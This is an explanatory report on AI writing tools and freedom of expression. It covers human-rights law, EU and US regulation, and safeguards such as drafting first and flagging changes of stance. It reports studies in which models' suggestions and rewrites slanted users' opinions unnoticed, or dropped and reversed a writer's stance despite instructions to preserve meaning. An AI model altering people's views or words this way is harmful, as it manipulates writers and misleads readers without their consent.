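A platform could test the idea by turning on a writing tool in some randomly chosen communities but not others. Researchers would survey members who never use the tool, before the change and several times after. If their opinions moved in the direction of the tool's bias, the influence must have reached them through other people's posts. The study would need many separate communities, since people who read each other's posts do not provide independent evidence.

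## Whether suggestions widen or narrow freedom of expression

Suppose a council plans to close a fire station, and a resident writes, "Only an idiot would close it. You try carrying my mum down four flights of stairs." A language model's rewrite could make the comment more persuasive and remove the insult to the councillors. But it could also replace the objection with a hope that the council will "consider vulnerable residents". Whether the rewrite widens or narrows freedom of expression depends on which part of that freedom is being considered, and whose.

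### Holding an opinion, expressing it and taking part

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, protects opinions more strongly than expression. It gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference and allows no exceptions to that right. In its General Comment No. 34 (2011), the United Nations committee that monitors the treaty adds that nobody may coerce a person into holding or abandoning an opinion, and that people are free not to express one.

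States may restrict expression only by law and only as far as necessary. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe's *General comment No. 34 on Article 19 ICCPR* lists the permitted grounds: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and morals.

People's interest in taking part without being driven out by abuse follows from everyone having the same right to speak, though Article 19 has no separate paragraph on it. The committee expects states to protect people from attacks meant to silence them. That interest can justify some limits on what others say, but never interference with what they think.

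The treaty binds states, not companies, so a platform does not breach it by offering a slanted rewrite. But states must protect people from private interference, and under UN principles, companies should respect human rights. The OSCE's *Joint Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom* (2025) affirms that AI cannot claim human rights, so the model has no rights to weigh against the writer's.

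Autocomplete also raises the question of freedom of thought, which a different article of the treaty protects absolutely. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021) was the first attempt within the UN to set out what this right covers. Shaheed, then the UN's independent expert on freedom of religion or belief, cites a common distinction between thought as a process and opinion as its result. People often work out what they think by putting it into words, so both are hard to separate from expression, and a suggestion that arrives mid-sentence can affect all three.

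The right does not shield people from persuasion, which is part of ordinary life. To tell persuasion from manipulation, Shaheed suggests asking four questions:

- Did the person freely consent, knowing what they were agreeing to?
- Would a reasonable person notice the influence?
- Does the influencer use greater power to promote one view, and can the person change or appeal the result?
- Does the influence cause harm? (Scholars disagree about whether manipulation requires harm.)

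These questions come from legal scholarship, and courts have hardly ever ruled on freedom of thought. One reason for caution is that the right is absolute. If every slanted suggestion counted as interference, no benefit could justify making one, and the same reasoning might apply to newspaper editors and advertisers.

### The case that suggestions widen expression

Abuse already affects who speaks in a forum without writing tools, so such a forum is not neutral. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 27% of Americans said they had decided not to post something after seeing others harassed. Carstens and Friess, who criticise civility software, also cite research in which frequent exposure to incivility made it seem normal and strengthened negative stereotypes of minorities.

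People who stay in a discussion have to find the right words while under attack. Shahid and colleagues point out that many earlier tools discouraged offensive language but left users to work out constructive replies themselves. In research they cite, people preferred ready-made questions and sentence openers to starting from scratch. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026) says that generative AI can lower barriers of language and style, and that features such as speech-to-text help people with disabilities.

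The resident can also ignore an optional suggestion and post the original comment, whereas a moderator who deletes the comment removes the objection along with the insult. If some people drop their insults because of suggestions, moderators have less to delete and more opinions stay up. Adults ask friends and editors for advice that may sway them. Denying them a tool because it might sway them too would limit their freedom to choose how they express themselves.

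The argument that suggestions widen freedom of expression depends on the tools bringing in people who would otherwise stay silent, and there is little evidence that they do. The experiments paid everyone to write, so they couldn't test this, and Change.org's tool produced no detectable rise in the number of people starting petitions. The tools could still help people who already take part, but that would be a smaller gain for freedom of expression.

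### The case that suggestions narrow it

A suggestion is fully optional only if refusing it has no downside. A platform can make refusal harder by putting its rewrite in the text box and the original behind a menu, or by removing the option to write without AI, as Change.org did for some visitors. If the platform also ranks comments by constructiveness, a writer who refuses its suggestions may lose readers.

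A suggestion to soften a comment may lead writers to change it even if the platform never penalises anyone. Writers usually cannot see how a moderation system works, so they may take the suggestion as a sign that the original could be penalised. Carstens and Friess warn that people may censor themselves as such systems spread.

People cannot refuse an influence they don't notice. Most participants in the autocomplete experiments thought the biased suggestions were balanced, and warnings did not remove the suggestions' effect on their attitudes. A writer who accepts a suggestion has agreed to its words, but may not know that the assistant favours one side.

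A platform can give millions of people suggestions from the same model, whereas a friend's advice is one influence among many. The Council of Europe's note cites a study in which AI improved individual product ideas but reduced the diversity of ideas across participants by 41%. Each participant could reasonably have welcomed the help, so individual consent cannot prevent this loss of diversity.

A defender of suggestions could reply that most of these objections apply to defaults, rankings and moderation, which a platform could change while keeping the suggestions. That is a good reply to the complaints about pressure, but not to the objections about unnoticed influence or lost variety, which arise even when users can refuse suggestions without difficulty or penalty.

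### Three ways to use the same tool

The table applies Shaheed's questions to three ways of handling the resident's comment about the fire station.

| | Optional rewrite | Rewrite after a warning | Ranking by constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Asks for better wording, not a new opinion | May accept only to clear the warning | Often agrees only by joining the forum |
| Visibility | Sees the new text, but may miss a change of stance | Sees the warning, but perhaps not the rule behind it | Usually sees neither the score nor its effect |
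| Power | Can refuse at no cost | Can refuse, but may fear a penalty | Can refuse to rewrite, but not to be ranked |
| Possible harm | The objection disappears from the text | The resident abandons the comment | Few people read the objection |

The *optional rewrite* is the easiest to defend. If the resident notices that the rewrite dropped the objection, they can reject it and lose only a few seconds. If they miss the change, their comment no longer says what they meant, even though they accepted it freely. The tool is therefore likely to widen expression only if writers can easily tell when it has changed the position in their text.

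*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) describes a randomised experiment on Twitter that tested warnings, using a prompt that asked people to reconsider posts that seemed offensive. People revised 22% of the flagged posts and abandoned 9%. Those who got the prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than those who did not, which benefited the people who would have received those tweets.

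Those figures do not show how many of the abandoned posts contained a legitimate opinion. An abandoned post could be a slur, or an account of racism that the software flagged by mistake. Twitter's prompt did not offer a rewrite. Adding one might lead fewer people to give up, but it would also let them clear the warning quickly without checking what the new text says. Pointing out the phrase that triggered the warning and letting the writer fix it would be safer. The tool could offer a rewrite only on request, and state whether posting the original has any consequences.

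*Ranking* puts the most pressure on writers because it affects them even if they never open the tool. Suppose 80 of 100 comments support closing the station and 20 oppose it, and readers see only comments above a certain score. If 30% of the supporters' comments pass but only 10% of the angrier opponents' comments do, readers see 24 supporters and 2 opponents:

2 / 26 = 8%

The opponents wrote 20% of the comments. If they all used the rewriting tool and 30% of their comments passed too, 6 of the 30 visible comments would be theirs. If the tool removed the objection from 2 of those 6, only 4 of the 30 (13%) would oppose the closure. That is still more than 8%, so the opponents have a reason to use a tool that misrepresents some of them. The tool would leave them worse off only if it removed the objection from at least 4 of the 6.

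Ranking can also help people take part. Readers in the experiment by Saltz and colleagues found a comment section less hostile when the most constructive comments came first. Any forum with more comments than people will read also has to order them somehow. A forum could keep much of this benefit by letting readers choose the order and by checking whether each side's share of the visible comments roughly matches its share of all comments.

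### Blunt speech, in-group humour and who sets the standard

Some communities express friendship or skill through language that a civility tool would try to remove. Carstens and Friess cite William Labov's 1972 study of young Black people in cities, which found that ritual insults could strengthen a group's bonds and display verbal skill. A tool that rewrote these insults would misclassify them as uncivil and make the group's conversation less distinctive.

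Since *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights has held that freedom of expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". According to a Council of Europe note, automated moderation is particularly likely to harm expression when it misses the context of parody, satire or art.

A platform that sets one standard for everyone can apply it consistently and protect people whom members of a community like to insult. But it may impose the manners of its designers or of its largest group of users. Carstens and Friess point out that disenfranchised minorities have often been accused of incivility.

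A standard set by members is more likely to fit how they talk, but it may also affect people who had no say in it. Regulars on a gaming forum may agree that jokes about women are harmless, while the women who might have objected have already left. A vote among the remaining members would then confirm their exclusion.

As a workable compromise, the platform could prohibit threats and attacks on people for belonging to a group, and each community could decide whether to allow swearing, sarcasm and teasing. Carstens and Friess cite Zizi Papacharissi, who similarly distinguishes rudeness from incivility that threatens democracy, especially attacks on social groups. Writers could still ask for a politer draft in a blunt community, or turn off tone advice in a polite one.

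People will often dispute the boundary, so the platform should consult the likely targets as well as regular users. The Council of Europe's note supports involving the people such rules affect, but no trial seems to have compared writing tools that follow a platform's standard with tools that follow a community's.

Governments could set the standard instead, but some of the people Shaheed consulted warned that if states had a duty to create ideal conditions for free thought, they could use it to justify controlling communication. A law requiring every comment to be "constructive" would give a government the same power over style that critics fear companies having.

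### What EU law covers

EU law does not prohibit a writing tool from favouring one side. The Digital Services Act and the AI Act impose duties that might apply to such a tool, but neither was written to address subtle changes to users' posts.

Under the *Digital Services Act*, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including negative effects on freedom of expression, civic discourse and elections. They must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These duties could cover a large platform's own rewriting tool but would not cover a small forum's.

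Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a court would treat biased rewriting as a systemic risk. They accept that it could harm free expression and civic discourse, but say more research is needed to show that it does. They also argue that the risks regulators have focused on, such as disinformation, involve false or misleading content, whereas a slanted rewrite may contain no falsehoods.

The second argument is weaker than the first. The Act covers both actual and foreseeable harm, and its wording on expression and civic discourse does not require the content to be false. A regulator could reasonably ask a platform to test its rewriting tool on posts from both sides, although no court appears to have ruled on this.

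Other provisions may matter more in practice. Article 25 prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive users or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A tool that promises better wording but changes the user's stance without marking the change might breach it. Tsirtsis and colleagues do not discuss Article 25, which would not obviously cover a slant the user could have spotted.

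Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria they use to rank content, so a platform that ranks by constructiveness must say so. The Act also requires platforms to give reasons when they demote a post for breaking their rules, but a low place in an ordinary ranking may not count as a demotion. Small companies are exempt from Article 27. Much of the research on ranking by constructiveness used newspaper comments, but newspapers' comment sections generally fall outside the Act's rules for platforms.

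Since February 2025, the *AI Act* has prohibited companies from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. This might cover an assistant secretly designed to mislead voters, but it is unlikely to cover an unintended slant in a comment on gun control, because both the technique and the harm would be hard to prove.

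The Act's rules for general-purpose models require developers to document how they trained and tested them. Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether this includes testing for a push to one side. Developers of the most capable models also have to assess systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) by the number of training tokens and by six. Google's Gemma 3 12B, which shifted posts on most of the topics that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested, has 12 billion parameters and trained on about 12 trillion tokens:

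6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) = 8.6 × 10²³

That is less than a tenth of the threshold, so these extra duties would probably not apply to it. A model's size is a poor guide to how much it could slant people's posts.

Tsirtsis and colleagues think that biased editing would probably not count as a systemic risk, even for larger models. This is plausible but not certain, because the Act's definition includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers also lists harmful manipulation, but describes it as strategic, which does not fit an accidental slant well.

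The Act's "high-risk" category includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. Because a button for polishing posts has no such purpose, Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that the category does not cover it. They also note that the duty to disclose AI-generated text mainly concerns text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and that it does not apply if a person reviews the text and takes editorial responsibility for it.

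Another rule requires AI providers to mark generated text so that software can detect it. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's meaning. A tool that reverses someone's stance would have trouble claiming this exemption. But the mark would show only that AI had produced the text, not that it had changed the author's opinion.

The European Commission can now enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine developers 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

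Tsirtsis and colleagues remain sceptical about enforcement, partly because large technology companies oppose EU rules. However, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Without such access, outsiders would struggle to produce the evidence of harm that Tsirtsis and colleagues say is missing.

### The Council of Europe and the United States

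The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has addressed AI-assisted writing more directly. Its *New Guidance Note on Generative AI Implications for Freedom of Expression* announced that one of the organisation's committees had adopted the note in December 2025. The guidance is not binding, according to the organisation's *Public consultation on the draft guidance note*.

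The note leaves open whether AI-assisted expression deserves the same protection as other human expression. It proposes considering how much the person controlled the output, how developers designed the system, what the person meant to say, and how far the output departs from that. By these criteria, a corrected version of the resident's comment has a strong claim to protection as the resident's own speech, but the claim is weaker for a version that drops the objection.

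A state could misuse the last criterion to give AI-assisted posts less protection, which would hurt people who depend on help to write. The criterion makes more sense as a reason to protect the writer from the tool. The note recommends that governments set up independent observatories to test AI systems, and that users be able to download their prompts and the texts they wrote with AI. With those records, the resident could compare the posted comment with the original draft.

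In the United States, the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A user normally cannot invoke it against a platform that slants their comment or ranks it low, but the platform can invoke it against a state that tries to regulate its choices.

The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, which had not properly examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards. A government may not interfere just to create what it considers a better balance of views. A forum that ranks comments by how constructive they are would therefore have a strong defence against a law banning that ranking.

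The decision gives less guidance on automated suggestions. The majority left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a company is still making an expressive choice if it leaves an AI model to decide which posts are hateful. Rewriting goes further than ranking, because the platform's model changes the words of a comment that appears under the user's name. A law requiring neutral suggestions would probably still face a First Amendment challenge, since someone would have to decide what counts as neutral.

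A law that required only disclosure might have a better chance of being upheld. In *Moody*, the Court told the lower courts to ask whether the rules requiring platforms to explain their moderation decisions would unduly burden expression. Requiring a company to publish its tool's instructions would raise a similar question, but the company could still write those instructions as it chose.

### Safeguards that both sides could accept

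Supporters of writing tools want people to keep access to help with writing, while critics want writers to keep control of their opinions. Several safeguards serve both aims, but researchers have tested few of them directly.

*Drafting first* means that the tool offers text only after the writer has stated a position. This approach has the best experimental support, since Röttger and colleagues found that AI distorted readers' impressions of a writer less when it started from a full paragraph. But they did not test whether drafting first protects the writer's own attitude. It also cannot guarantee an accurate rewrite, since Tsirtsis and colleagues gave the models complete posts and some of the rewrites still took the opposite position. Critics could accept drafting first as a default, and supporters could too if people who struggle to start writing could turn it off.

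*Showing changes of stance* addresses that remaining problem. LinkedIn's Post Proofreader already marks changes in wording, but nobody appears to have tested whether such marks help writers notice a change of opinion. An automatic alert would be less reliable than it sounds. The classifiers in the study by Tsirtsis and colleagues put 87% of Twitter posts on the correct side. If a tool used them to score the draft and the rewrite, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly report a change in

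2 × 0.87 × 0.13 = 23%

of rewrites that had kept the writer's stance. Errors on two similar texts would probably coincide more often than that, which would reduce the false alarms. Even so, writers might learn to ignore them. The tool could instead state the position it finds in the rewrite ("This comment no longer opposes the closure") and ask the writer to confirm it. This would still depend on writers reading the question.

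Publishing the tool's instructions helps outsiders find the source of a bias, as the audit of X's "Explain this post" showed. It helps less when the slant comes from training. Tsirtsis and colleagues instructed every model to preserve the writer's meaning, so someone reading only those instructions would have expected no bias. Platforms should therefore also publish tests on comments from both sides, broken down by topic. Companies may object that publication helps people evade moderation, but this concern justifies secrecy less for a writing assistant than for a spam filter.

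A platform would make its suggestions more clearly optional if it promised, beside each one, not to use a writer's refusal when it ranks or moderates comments. The promise would not help if the ranking system rewarded the same qualities as the writing tool, so the platform would also have to offer another way to sort comments, such as newest first.

A forum could test this by randomly showing the promise to some writers and not others, then comparing how many in each group accept a rewrite, keep their original stance or abandon their comment. The forum should ask permission before recording unpublished drafts, since recording them without consent could make people afraid to write what they think.
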